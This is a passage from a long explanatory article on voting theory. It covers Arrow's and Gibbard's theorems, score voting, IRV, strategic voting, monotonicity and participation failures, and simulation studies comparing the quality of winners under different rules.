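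Since A and C could be any of the other candidates, the pivotal voter is a dictator. Independence matters most in step 3, where it allows the proof to combine results from two different elections.

*Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) gives a new short proof of Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties. A profile is dictatorial if the collective ranking matches some voter's ranking and nobody with a different ranking can change it alone. If every profile is dictatorial, the same voter is the dictator in all of them. If some profile is not, independence lets us rearrange the ballots, without changing the collective ranking, until all the voters rank one candidate above another but the collective ranking reverses them, which violates unanimity.

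Most attempts to avoid the result relax one of two conditions. One can give up unrestricted domain if voters' preferences are single-peaked. Black also showed that with an odd number of such voters, majority comparison always produces a ranking, so it meets the other four conditions. It also produces a ranking for the 100 voters, despite their even number, because no pair of candidates ties. But real voters may care about more than one issue, and then cycles are possible.

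Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, instead challenges independence itself, calling the condition "unjustifiably strong" and arguing that the impossibility disappears once it is modified appropriately. This objection has some merit, because a voter who ranks five other candidates between X and Y may strongly prefer X, and Arrow's condition makes a rule ignore that information. But a rule that uses it gives parties a reason to nominate extra candidates, as the Borda example shows.

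### Does score voting escape the theorem?

Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to score voting, because the theorem is about rankings and score ballots contain numbers. If its conditions are restated for scores, independence requires that the collective order of X and Y depend only on the scores voters give them. Score voting meets this condition because a candidate's total is the sum of that candidate's own scores. It also meets the other four, because any set of ballots produces totals, totals cannot form a cycle, a candidate whom everyone scores above another has a higher total, and one voter can always offset another's scores.

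If voters' scores stay fixed, a losing candidate can withdraw under score voting without affecting the result. Menton (2010), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, gives an example with 11 voters, each of whom gives one point to a favourite and none to anyone else. Five choose A, four choose B and two choose C. If C withdraws, A still wins under score voting, five to four. Under plurality, C's supporters would switch to B, who would win six to five. But A wins under score voting only because C's supporters still give zero to both remaining candidates. Menton calls this rational for voters who see no difference between the two, but both of C's supporters prefer B to A.

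Voters who do have a preference may well rescale their scores to fit the candidates in the race. Take the earlier two-candidate election in which B won under score voting although 51 of the 100 voters preferred A, and add a candidate D to whom everybody gives 0:

| Voters | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 49 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total points | 255 | 449 | 0 |

B still wins. If D withdraws and all the voters use the full scale for the two remaining candidates, A's supporters lower B from 4 to 0, and A wins by 255 to 245. D was therefore a spoiler despite receiving no points. If A's supporters had lowered B only to 1, B would still have won, by 296 to 255.

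If B's supporters had given D one point instead of none, B and D would have been clones. Score voting with rescaling therefore also fails clone independence, and, as with the Borda count, adding a clone can help the original candidate. B's party could gain by nominating a hopeless candidate whose presence leads A's supporters to give B a higher score.

Menton studies a version of score voting in which ballots are rescaled during the count. If the scale runs from 0 to *k*, and the highest and lowest scores on a ballot are *m* and *n*, a score of *s* becomes *k*(*s* − *n*)/(*m* − *n*). For A's supporters, B's score is 5 × (4 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 4 with D in the race and 5 × (4 − 4)/(5 − 4) = 0 without D. In Menton's example, a candidate who wins by 14 points to 12 loses by 14 to 16 if a third candidate withdraws.

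If scores are fixed, a dishonest organiser can never make a losing candidate win by adding others to the ballot. Rescaling makes this possible, but Menton proves that finding the right candidates to add is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. This difficulty offers little protection in an ordinary election, where an organiser with good polling could test a handful of possible candidates one by one.

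Rescaling brings back spoilers because score voting becomes majority rule when only two candidates remain and every voter uses the full scale. The cycle among three voters then guarantees that one of the candidates will be a spoiler. Score voting can avoid this only if some voters with a preference leave part of the scale unused in a two-candidate race. Those voters would have less influence on the result, since scoring the candidates 5 and 4 has only a fifth as much effect on the gap between them as scoring them 5 and 0. A's supporters, the majority, would lose an election they could have won. This also gives voters an incentive to vote strategically, a problem that Gibbard's theorem shows applies to score ballots too.

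### Comparing one voter's scores with another's

The economist Amartya Sen asked whether Arrow's impossibility could be avoided if voters honestly reported numbers instead of rankings. He used utilities, which measure how much each person would benefit from each option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proved in 1970 that utilities can avoid the impossibility only if one person's utilities can be compared with another's.

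If utilities are not comparable between people, each person's numbers have their own arbitrary zero and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding a constant to one person's utilities, or multiplying them by a positive number, should therefore not change the collective ranking. For example, if a voter's utilities are 5 for A and 4 for B, subtracting 4 from both and multiplying by 5 gives 5 and 0. A rule that must treat these pairs as equivalent cannot distinguish a mild preference for A from a strong one. If independence also prevents the rule from using the utilities of other candidates, it can use only each voter's order of A and B, which is the information Arrow allowed, so his theorem applies again.

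Adding up scores does not meet this requirement. Multiplying the utilities of A's 51 supporters by ten raises their combined preference for A over B from 51 points to 510, more than the other side's 245. Sen's theorem bears on the earlier question of whether the highest total indicates the greatest social utility. It does not show that score voting has spoilers when the numbers on the ballots stay fixed.

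Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who defend grading, answer this by arguing that voters can share a "common language" of grades, such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor". If everyone knows roughly what "good" means, voters can judge each candidate against that standard and need not change a grade when another candidate withdraws. Their own method compares median grades instead of totals. In the election with D, it would elect A, whose median is 5, over B, whose median is 4. But their argument for a common language would also support score voting.

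The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they never say precisely what a common language is. It cites Michael Morreau's 2016 result that if people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. The French voters Baujard and colleagues studied graded differently when the scale changed, so their numerical grades, at least, had no fixed meaning.

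Arrow came to take grading seriously. In a 2012 interview, he described a ballot on which voters sort candidates into three or four classes, from very good to bad, and said this possibility was "not included in my theorem".

Defenders of score voting can also give up the claim that scores measure utility and treat them as votes. All voters use the same scale, so they have the same maximum influence, just as they each have one vote under plurality. This makes it legitimate to add the points without comparing anyone's feelings. But this view gives A's supporters no reason to leave B at 4 after D withdraws, and score voting is free of spoilers only if they leave that score unchanged.

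## Strategic voting and votes that backfire

Strategic voting means casting an insincere ballot to get a result one prefers. It sometimes works under plurality, IRV and score voting, but the kind of insincerity that works and the information voters need differ by method.

### What voters can gain under each rule

The 100 voters again rank the candidates A, C, B (40 voters), B, C, A (35) and C, B, A (25). Under plurality, A wins if everyone votes sincerely, but six of C's supporters can elect B, whom all of C's supporters prefer to A, by voting for B instead. In this strategy, called compromise, a voter supports a less-liked candidate to keep out a worse one.

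Sixteen of B's supporters could instead switch to C, who would then win 41 to 40. Both groups want to stop A, but if six of C's supporters and 16 of B's all switch at once, A wins. Voters usually rely on polls to decide which group switches. Here polls would show C in third place, so C's supporters would switch to B, even though C is the Condorcet winner. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, warn that a popular candidate can lose this way simply because everyone expects that candidate to lose, and that the votes will not show how popular the candidate was.

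Under IRV, A's supporters are the ones with a reason to compromise, because sincere ballots elect B, their last choice. If eight of them put C first, IRV eliminates A and C wins. Any larger number up to 40 also works, but seven would be too few. The need to compromise is hard to see because A leads on first choices. A's supporters would have to realise that A would lose the last round to any opponent.

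Another strategy is burial, which means ranking a strong rival below candidates one likes less. Suppose 51 voters rank three candidates A, B, C and 49 rank them B, A, C. Under the Borda count, A wins by 151 points to 149. If three of B's supporters move A below C, A drops to 148 and B wins. Burial never works under plurality or IRV. Plurality ballots have no lower ranks, and IRV doesn't count a voter's lower ranks until the higher choices have been eliminated.

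Under score voting, the usual strategy is to exaggerate by moving scores towards the ends of the scale. We can treat the earlier scores that elected C as sincere. A's and B's supporters gave C a 3, and C's supporters gave B a 2.

| Change from the sincere scores | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 225 | 350 | C |
| A's supporters cut C to 0 | 200 | 225 | 230 | C |
| B's supporters cut C to 0 | 200 | 225 | 245 | C |
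| Both groups cut C to 0 | 200 | 225 | 125 | B |
| Both cut C to 0, and C's supporters cut B to 0 | 200 | 175 | 125 | A |
| B's supporters cut C to 0, but A's raise C to 5 | 200 | 225 | 325 | C |

Neither group can defeat C on its own. If both try, B wins, which is the worst result for A's supporters. A's supporters would gain from lowering C's score only if C's supporters also refused to help B. The political scientist Jack Nagel has compared this kind of contest under approval voting to a game of chicken. B's and C's supporters each want the other side to give way, but if neither does, A wins.

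### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that no reasonable rule avoids such incentives altogether. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from ranked ballots without using chance. If voters may submit any ranking and at least three candidates can win, then either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

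The theorem follows from Arrow's. Assume that nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Suppose x wins, and one voter then changes their ballot without moving anyone from below x to above x. Then x must still win. Suppose y won instead. If the voter had ranked y above x on the old ballot, they would have gained by switching to the new one, so they must have ranked x above y. If they ranked x above y on the new ballot, a voter who sincerely held that ranking would gain by submitting the old one, so they must now rank y above x. But then y has moved from below x to above x, which we ruled out.

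It follows that x wins whenever every voter ranks x first. If x wins with some set of ballots, moving x to the top of every ballot raises no other candidate above x, so x still wins, however the voters rank the others. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) shows that, provided every candidate can win, these two properties together are equivalent to voters never having an incentive to misreport their rankings.

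We can now use the rule to build a collective ranking. To compare x and y, move both to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order of the two, and see which of them wins. (Nobody else can. If w won, we could move x to first place on every ballot without anyone overtaking w, and w would win although everybody ranked x first.) This comparison meets Arrow's conditions:

- It depends only on how each voter ranks x against y, because the order of the candidates below them cannot change the winner.
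- If everyone prefers x to y, x wins.
- It never produces a cycle. If we move three candidates to the top together, the one who wins will still win when we move either of the others down, and so beats both.

By Arrow's theorem, the collective ranking has a dictator. The dictator's favourite, x, must also win every election. If w won instead, w would still win after we moved w and x to the top of every ballot, so the collective ranking would put w above x, even though the dictator prefers x. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves this result using groups of voters who can block a candidate instead of Arrow's theorem, but the argument closely resembles a proof of Arrow's theorem.

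This theorem does not cover score ballots, because they are not rankings, but a broader one does. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) covers any procedure in which people choose among permitted actions and those actions together determine the result without chance. If at least three results are possible and there is no dictator, then some voter can have preferences for which the best ballot depends on what the others do.

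If every voter always had such a ballot, a clerk could ask the voters for their rankings and fill in the best ballot for each. Nobody could gain by lying to the clerk, so by the first theorem the clerk's procedure would have a dictator, and the original method would have one too.

Under score voting, the best score to give a candidate can depend on which race is close. A voter who prefers A to C and C to B should give C 0 if the close race is between A and C, but 5 if it is between C and B. With only two candidates, it is always best to give 5 to the preferred one and 0 to the other.

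### How often, how easily and with what information

The theorems show only that an opportunity for strategy exists in some profile, not how common such profiles are or whether voters could recognise one.

They also depend on their assumptions. If preferences are single-peaked along a line that everyone agrees on, officials can elect the median voter's favourite (C in the 100-voter election), and nobody can gain by lying. An A supporter who claimed to favour B would only push the median towards B. But officials cannot make voters' real preferences fit a line, and as Conitzer and Walsh point out, rejecting ballots that don't fit would force those voters to misreport.

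A rule that uses chance can also avoid rewarding voters who misreport their preferences, but only under severe limits. Gibbard proved in 1977 that any such rule must be a lottery over two kinds of rule, those in which at most one voter's ballot counts and those in which at most two candidates can win. For example, officials could draw a single ballot and elect its first choice, which would give A a 40 per cent chance of winning. They could also pick two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them.

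The complexity of IRV's count gives little protection against strategic voting, and voters' uncertainty about how others will vote gives more. Some computer scientists hoped that strategy might be too hard to work out. Under plurality it is easy, since a voter only has to check what would happen if they voted for each candidate. For IRV, Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that finding a ballot that makes a given candidate win is NP-hard, even for a voter who knows all the other ballots. But their result concerns the worst case as the number of candidates grows. With three candidates there are only six full rankings to try, and Walsh found that an algorithm could often solve the problem quickly even with hundreds of candidates.

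A group's power to change the result also depends on its size. Conitzer and Walsh report that, for a very large class of voting rules and under certain assumptions about how votes are distributed, a group that grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters almost never has this power as the electorate grows, while a group that grows faster almost always does. For a million voters, the square root is only 1,000, but the result concerns randomly generated votes, which tend to produce very close elections. Real preferences have more structure, so estimating how vulnerable a particular rule is requires more realistic electorates.

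### The best score ballot

Gibbard's theorem implies that the best score ballot depends on how the voter expects others to vote. The voter can calculate the best ballot from those expectations. Let *u*(*i*) be the voter's benefit if candidate *i* wins, and *s*(*i*) the score the voter gives *i*. A single ballot can change the result only if two candidates are almost tied for first place. Let *p*(*i*,*j*) be the chance that *i* and *j* are so close that one point would decide between them.

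Assume that the electorate is large. Three-way ties are then rare enough to ignore, and scoring *i* five points above *j* is about five times as likely to decide between them as scoring *i* one point above *j*. The expected gain from this pair of candidates is therefore

*p*(*i*,*j*) × (*s*(*i*) − *s*(*j*)) × (*u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*)).

Adding up all the pairs and collecting the terms that contain *s*(*i*) shows that each score contributes *s*(*i*) × *V*(*i*) to the total, where

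*V*(*i*) = the sum over all other candidates *j* of *p*(*i*,*j*) × (*u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*)).

*V*(*i*) does not depend on the voter's scores. If it is positive, every extra point for *i* helps, so the voter should give *i* the maximum. If it is negative, the voter should give *i* zero. A score in between is never better than the better of these two extremes, and it is as good only if *V*(*i*) is exactly zero.

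An A supporter might get a benefit of 5 from A, 3 from C and 0 from B. For C, the formula gives 3*p*(B,C) − 2*p*(A,C). The voter should therefore give C a score of 5 if a close race between B and C is more than two-thirds as likely as one between A and C, and a score of 0 if it is less than two-thirds as likely.

A voter who knows nothing about the other voters can treat all close races as equally likely. Janson and Smith (2024), in *Better-than-average uniform random variables and Eulerian numbers*, show that under approval voting such a voter should approve every candidate whose benefit to them is above average. In the example the average benefit is 8/3, so C, at 3, gets the maximum score. If each voter's benefits are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, half the voters in a three-candidate race approve two candidates. With four candidates, only one voter in six approves just one.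 So strategic voters do not necessarily cast bullet votes.

A popular rule of thumb for voters with more information is to approve every candidate whose benefit to them exceeds the expected benefit of the election, which is the average of the candidates' benefits weighted by their chances of winning. Janson and Smith show that this rule can fail. Suppose a voter's benefits from A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0. Half of the other voters approve A but not B, half approve B but not A, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to approve C. A and B then have a 25 per cent chance each and C has 50 per cent, so the expected benefit is 4. Under the rule, the voter approves both A and B, which leaves the expected benefit at 4. Approving A alone breaks the tie between A and B and raises it to 5. The formula gives the right answer here because it uses the chances of close races, not the chances of winning.

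Polls can provide the necessary information. *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (Laslier, 2006) derives a rule for voters who know the expected order of finish. They should approve everyone they prefer to the expected winner, and approve the expected winner only if they prefer that candidate to the expected runner-up. In the 100-voter election, suppose a poll puts C first and A second. A's supporters approve only A, B's supporters approve B and C, and C's supporters approve only C. C gets 60 approvals, A gets 40 and B gets 35, which is the order the poll predicted.

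Laslier proved more generally that if all voters follow this rule and the result matches their expectations, the Condorcet winner is elected whenever there is one. In the table above, B won because A's and B's supporters had both lowered C's score to 0. If an accurate poll had shown B ahead, A's supporters would have raised C's score to 5. But the theorem assumes a large electorate with a small, independent chance that each vote goes unrecorded, and it does not guarantee that voters' expectations will settle. Laslier mentions an example by Brams and Fishburn in which repeated polls keep voters' choices cycling even though a Condorcet winner exists.

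A voter's best ballot may score one candidate above another whom the voter prefers. Suppose a voter ranks four candidates W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and the only possible close races are W against X and Y against Z. Under the formula, the best ballot gives 5 to W and Y and 0 to X and Z, although the voter prefers X to Y. This does not happen under Laslier's assumptions, because each candidate's most likely close race is with the leader. It never happens with three candidates, because the best ballot always gives the favourite 5 and the last choice 0.

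If everyone votes strategically, the middle of the scale adds little. Nuñez and Laslier (2010), in *Overstating*, found that in large elections with several candidates, strategic voters exaggerate so much that rules with different scales have the same equilibria. In small electorates, they don't necessarily exaggerate. *Generalizations of Divisor Methods to Approval and Score Voting* (2017) accepts that score voters have an incentive to use only the extremes but argues that they should still be free to give other scores. The incentive is also weak for any one voter, because a single ballot almost never decides a large election. A voter who values giving an honest opinion therefore loses very little by doing so.

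Critics worry more that voters have to decide how many candidates to approve. The political scientist Richard Niemi wrote in 1984, in a passage quoted by Laslier, that approval voting "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically". A voter who prefers A to C and C to B can approve A alone or both A and C without misstating any preference, so even a sincere voter has to decide whether to approve C.

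### Later-no-harm and favorite betrayal

Supporters of IRV and of score voting each favour a criterion that the other rule fails. A rule satisfies later-no-harm if supporting an additional candidate can never hurt anyone the voter likes better. Plurality satisfies it trivially, and IRV satisfies it because a ballot passes to the second choice only after the first is eliminated.

Score voting fails the later-no-harm criterion, which requires that supporting a lower choice never cause a voter's favorite to lose. If all voters give points only to their favorite (a bullet vote), A wins with 200 points and C has 125. If A's supporters then each give C two points, C beats their favorite by 205 to 200. Some of them may therefore prefer to leave C at 0, a form of truncation (leaving out one's lower choices).

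Favourite betrayal means ranking or scoring another candidate above one's favourite to get a better result. Score voting never requires it, because giving a favourite the top score cannot help any other candidate. A voter who favours A but also wants to support C can give both a 5. Under plurality and IRV, voters sometimes have to betray their favourite. The eight A supporters who elect C under IRV must rank C above A to do so. If they put A first, A reaches the last round and B wins, however they rank the others.

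Sightline's *Don't Let this 'Voting Theorist' Curb Your Electoral Reform Momentum* (2017) argues for IRV over approval and score voting, in which supporting a second choice can hurt the first. It predicts that campaigns would therefore tell their supporters to support only one candidate, and that approval or score voting could then elect the Condorcet loser, as plurality can. It plays down favorite betrayal, estimating that honest voting was the best strategy for 83 per cent of voters in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, where IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner. The other 17 per cent could have gained only by abandoning a candidate who was leading in the polls.

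Advocates of score voting reply that a rule should at least let people support their favourite safely. Otherwise voters may abandon small parties for fear of helping the candidate they like least, and two large parties will keep dominating elections. These advocates also see less merit in later-no-harm, which the philosopher Michael Dummett called "quite unreasonable". A rule that satisfies later-no-harm has to ignore some evidence of compromise, since Douglas Woodall proved that no Condorcet method can satisfy it, assuming that one voter can always break a tie.

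Eight voters are enough to change the winner in the 100-voter election, and the other A supporters gain as well, so even a share as small as the 17 per cent in Burlington could matter. Sightline's argument about information is stronger. A's supporters are unlikely to desert a candidate who leads on first choices, whereas any campaign can see that points for C might hurt A. Score voting's failure therefore seems more likely to change how people vote. IRV's failure harms A's supporters when people vote honestly, because they get B, while honest voting under score voting gives them C. Which failure matters more therefore depends partly on how many voters act strategically, which can be learned only by observation.

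### When extra support makes a candidate lose

Under some rules a candidate can lose because of additional support. A rule is monotonic if raising the winner on some ballots, while leaving the order of the other candidates alone, never makes the winner lose. IRV is not monotonic. Here is a new profile of 100 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | B | C |
| 27 | A | C | B |
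| 30 | B | C | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 16 | C | A | B |
| 15 | C | B | A |

A has 37 first choices, B has 32 and C has 31. IRV eliminates C and transfers 16 of C's ballots to A and 15 to B, so A beats B by 53 to 47.

Now suppose that the two voters who rank the candidates B, A, C put A first instead. A has 39 first choices, B has 30 and C has 31, so B goes out instead of C. All 30 of B's ballots pass to C, and A loses to C by 61 to 39 despite having gained two first choices.

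The extra support hurts A because it comes from B, the opponent A could beat. C is the Condorcet winner in this profile and would beat B by 58 to 42. A originally won because a center squeeze eliminated C, but the two voters who switched from B to A kept C in the race.

In reverse, the example shows a strategy called pushover, in which voters help a weak opponent survive so that their favourite will face that opponent in the last round. Suppose A has 39 supporters and C is about to win. If two of A's supporters put B first, IRV eliminates C and A beats B by 53 to 47. Three or four would also be enough, but five would produce a tie in the last round, and six would make B win by 51 to 49. Pushover therefore requires much better information and coordination than the compromise strategy in the earlier election, where any number from eight to 40 was enough.

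Plurality and score voting are monotonic because their counts have only one stage. Under score voting, raising the winner's score increases the winner's total without changing the others. Under plurality, a voter who switches to the winner adds one vote to the winner and takes one from another candidate. Neither change can make the winner lose. Under IRV, taking a vote from another candidate can change who survives elimination to face the winner.

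Other elimination rules have the same defect. John H. Smith proved in 1973 that with three or more candidates, every rule that gives points for places in a ranking and eliminates the lowest-scoring candidate each round violates monotonicity. The Borda count is monotonic, for example, but the version that eliminates the candidate with the fewest points and then recounts is not.

### When voters do better by staying home

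A rule satisfies participation if voters who cast sincere ballots never get a worse result than they would have got by staying home. A violation is called a no-show paradox. The same profile gives an example under IRV. Suppose two of the 30 voters who rank the candidates B, C, A stay home. A then has 37 first choices, C has 31 and B has 30, so B is eliminated. Of B's ballots, 28 pass to C and two to A, and C beats A by 59 to 39. The two absent voters get C, their second choice, whereas A, their last choice, would have won if they had voted.

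Later-no-harm doesn't protect voters from this problem. Suppose the same two voters rank a hopeless fourth candidate, E, above B, C and A. If they complete their ballots, IRV eliminates E first, the ballots pass to B, and A wins as before. If they list only E, their ballots are exhausted and C wins. Ranking the other candidates doesn't hurt E, who loses either way, but it elects A, these voters' last choice, instead of C.

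Under plurality and score voting, a sincere ballot can never backfire in this way. Suppose x would win without a certain voter. If that voter turns up and scores the candidates sincerely, they give x at least as many points as any candidate they like less. No such candidate can overtake x, so the winner is either x or somebody the voter likes at least as much. The same argument applies to plurality, where the voter gives one point to their favourite and none to anyone else.

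The protection comes from adding up the scores. Balinski and Laraki's method also uses grades, but it compares their medians and can fail participation. Suppose two voters grade A "fair" and B "poor", and a third grades A "poor" and B "good". A wins with a median of "fair" against "poor". Now add two voters who grade A "excellent" and B "good". A's median is still "fair", but B's rises to "good", so B wins even though both new voters prefer A.

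Condorcet methods are not immune either. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates and enough voters, every Condorcet method that does not use chance sometimes violates participation. One such method, ranked pairs, accepts majority preferences in order of size and skips any that would complete a cycle. Take these 26 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
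| 8 | A | D | B | C |
| 7 | B | C | A | D |
| 7 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | A | B | C | D |

If the last four stay home, the largest majorities are for A over D, B over C and D over B, each by 15 to 7. Together they give the order A, D, B, C, so A wins. If the four vote, the majority for C over D grows to 18 to 8, while the one for D over B narrows to 15 to 11. Ranked pairs now accepts C over D first and skips D over B, which would complete a cycle. It then accepts B over A, by 14 to 12, so B wins even though the four all rank A first.

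With three candidates, some Condorcet methods always satisfy the participation criterion, but IRV can fail it. Defenders of IRV can answer that voters could hardly foresee such a failure, so it gives them no practical reason to stay home. That answers the worry about strategy, but a sincere vote can still hurt the person who cast it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court heard a similar defence in 2008, in a case about a seat-allocation rule that could make a party lose a seat in parliament by winning more votes. The court held that the rule was unconstitutional even if nobody could predict or plan the effect.

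## Winner quality and exposure to strategy in simulated elections

Researchers estimate how often a voting rule fails by simulating thousands of electorates and applying several rules to each one. In a simulation, they know how much each voter would benefit from each candidate, which nobody can observe in a real election. But the results depend on their assumptions about the voters, and different assumptions can change which rule performs best.

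### Building an electorate

The simplest model is impartial culture, in which each voter is randomly assigned a ranking, with all rankings equally likely. *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) compares this to each voter rolling a die, since three candidates can be ranked in six ways. A variant, impartial anonymous culture, makes every division of the voters among the six rankings equally likely, which allows for lopsided elections.

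In a large impartial-culture electorate, about a sixth of the voters hold each ranking of candidates A, B and C, so every contest is nearly tied. That is unrealistic, but it makes exact calculations possible. One step in a proof by McCune and Wilson gives the chance that A has more first choices than B, B has more than C, and IRV elects B because B beats A once C is eliminated. The small departures from an even split are equally likely to point in any direction, so the chance is the share of a sphere's surface on which all three conditions hold.

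That region is a triangle with angles of 60, 35.3 and 114.1 degrees. The area of a triangle on a sphere is proportional to the amount by which the sum of its angles exceeds 180 degrees. This excess is 29.4 degrees, and the whole sphere corresponds to 720 degrees, so the chance is 29.4/720, or 4.1 per cent. Since the first choices can come in six orders, plurality and IRV elect different candidates in about 24.5 per cent of these elections.

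A spatial model instead gives every voter and candidate a position in an issue space, with one dimension for each issue. Voters rank the candidates by distance, and a voter's utility from a candidate is minus the distance between them:

*u*(*v*,*c*) = −√[(*v*₁ − *c*₁)² + (*v*₂ − *c*₂)² + …]

Researchers usually draw the positions from a normal distribution (a bell curve), or from two bell curves side by side if they want a polarized electorate.

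The earlier 100-voter election fits such a model. If A and 40 voters are at 1 on a line, C and 25 voters at 5, and B and 35 voters at 8, the voters have the same rankings as before.

| Candidate | Position | First choices | Total distance from all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 345 |
| C | 5 | 25 | 265 |
| B | 8 | 35 | 355 |

C has the smallest total distance and so the highest social utility. Plurality elects A, and IRV elects B, who has the lowest social utility of the three. If voters turn distances into scores from 0 to 5, giving their favourite 5 and their last choice 0, C wins under score voting with about 311 points to B's 206 and A's 200.

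### Measuring the quality of winners

Researchers mostly use two measures. Condorcet efficiency counts only elections that have a Condorcet winner:

Condorcet efficiency = (elections in which the rule elects the Condorcet winner) ÷ (elections with a Condorcet winner).

Social utility efficiency compares the rule's winners with the best candidates and with candidates picked at random:

Social utility efficiency = (*W* − *R*) ÷ (*M* − *R*).

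Here *W* is the average social utility of the rule's winners, *M* that of the best candidate in each election, and *R* that of a random candidate. A rule that always elects the best candidate scores 100 per cent, and one that does only as well as choosing at random scores zero. In the election above, C would score 100 per cent, A −41 and B −59, so both plurality and IRV do worse than choosing at random. Some researchers use a simpler measure, the share of elections in which the rule elects the candidate with the highest social utility.

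In the most common spatial model, the Condorcet winner is usually also the candidate with the highest social utility. If the voters form a round, symmetrical cloud and candidate X is nearer its center than candidate Y, the center is on X's side of the line halfway between them, and so are more than half of the voters. The candidate nearest the center therefore beats everybody else one-on-one, and also has the smallest average distance from the voters. A study that uses this model is therefore almost certain to find that Condorcet methods produce high social utility.

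It also makes cycles very rare, whereas impartial culture produces too many. In *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023) aim for a rate between the two. They model voters in clusters of different sizes, which can differ from one group of issues to another. The resulting electorate can be asymmetrical, so cycles can occur.

Spatial models also leave out competence and honesty, qualities that nearly all voters want. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) argues that differences in quality make cycles less likely, while disagreement over several issues makes them more likely. The paper studies how rules behave when there is a cycle, so it uses purely spatial simulations. The Borda count does poorly in them, which the paper attributes to Borda being designed for judging excellence.

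### Results when voters are sincere

In 1984 the mathematician Samuel Merrill compared the efficiency of several voting rules using both random utilities and a spatial model, and later researchers have largely followed his approach. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman report in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (2015) that Merrill and two earlier authors all found relatively high efficiency for the Borda count and approval voting and low efficiency for plurality. In 1991 Merrill and Tideman built 96 elections from Americans' ratings of presidential candidates instead of invented utilities.

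Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit returned to Merrill's question in *The Social Utility of Voting Revisited* (2024). They estimated the social utility of winners under different voting rules in spatial models with varying numbers of dimensions. McCune and Wilson based their models on this work and added voters who rank only one candidate.

The research company Mathematica ran one of the largest comparisons, *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* (Zhang, Killewald and colleagues, 2025). The study simulated over half a million US Senate elections under eight rules, using survey data from the American National Election Studies. It tested how well each rule resisted spoilers and elected centrist, representative and majority-preferred winners. Plurality and IRV ranked lowest on every measure. The Condorcet methods did much better and hardly differed from one another. These rankings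 held under different assumptions about polarization, party loyalty, incomplete ballots, primaries and the number of candidates.

That is strong evidence that IRV fails to elect some majority-preferred candidates whom a Condorcet method would elect. The evidence that Condorcet methods are better overall is weaker, because a test of whether a majority prefers the winner favours them by definition. Zhang and colleagues did not model strategic voting, and they warn that people may question the legitimacy of a winner who trails in first choices. They also found that only Copeland's method, which elects the candidate who wins the most two-way contests, was free of spoilers. That finding can hold only for the simulated elections, since every rule that follows the majority has a spoiler in a three-way cycle.

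Green-Armytage and colleagues tested 54 voting rules, including score voting. Their main data came from 610 German surveys between 1977 and 2008, in each of which about a thousand people rated politicians. They treated every set of three politicians in a survey as an election, which produced 126,637 elections, and used the ratings as utilities. The last column shows how often some group of voters could have gained by voting insincerely.

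| Rule | Elects the candidate with the highest social utility | A group could gain from strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 90.3% | 22.5% |
| IRV | 94.5% | 2.0% |
| Score voting, ratings copied onto the ballot | 100% | 81.9% |
| Score voting, each ballot stretched to the full scale | 95.5% | 29.7% |
| Approval voting | 95.4% | 28.1% |
| Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise IRV | 95.2% | 2.0% |

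Most of the differences in the middle column are small. Plurality is clearly the worst of the six, but it still elects the best of three candidates nine times out of ten. Electing the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot elects the best candidate only 52 per cent of the time. IRV is about four points better than plurality and one point worse than approval voting or stretched scores. The Borda count, at 95.4 per cent, did better than any other rule that uses only rankings, although it had done poorly in the purely spatial simulations.

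### How utilities become scores

Score voting gets 100 per cent in the table because the simulation has voters copy their utilities onto the ballot, so the candidate with the most points always has the highest social utility. When the computer stretches the scores on each ballot, as in Menton's version of the rule, most of score voting's advantage over approval voting and Condorcet methods disappears.

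In their spatial simulations, Green-Armytage and colleagues copied utilities onto a single scale for all voters, giving the maximum score to the highest utility that any voter got from any candidate and zero to the lowest. A voter far from all three candidates might then score them 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real voters probably do something between this and stretching their scores to fill the scale, but few people who care who wins would use only a fifth of it.

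Approval voting needs a similar assumption about how many candidates a sincere voter approves. Green-Armytage and colleagues had sincere voters approve everyone at least as good as their average candidate. Wolk and colleagues used a stricter threshold, requiring a candidate to be at least 40 per cent of the way from the voter's average candidate to the favourite.

Wolk and colleagues tested approval voting and STAR (score then automatic runoff), but not ordinary score voting. In STAR, voters score candidates from 0 to 5, and the two with the highest totals go to a runoff, where each ballot counts as one vote for the finalist it scores higher. In 10,000 simulated electorates, each with six candidates and 5,001 voters, STAR and a Condorcet method had the highest social utility efficiency. Because ordinary score voting has no runoff, STAR's result does not show that score voting would do equally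 well.

These authors have a stake in the result. Sara Wolk runs the Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for STAR. But the work is harder to dismiss as advocacy because Jameson Quinn ran his first simulations before serious campaigning for STAR began, and he had expected them to favour a different family of rules, based on median grades. The team also published its code and reported broadly similar results when it repeated its tests with other models and with three, nine and twelve candidates.

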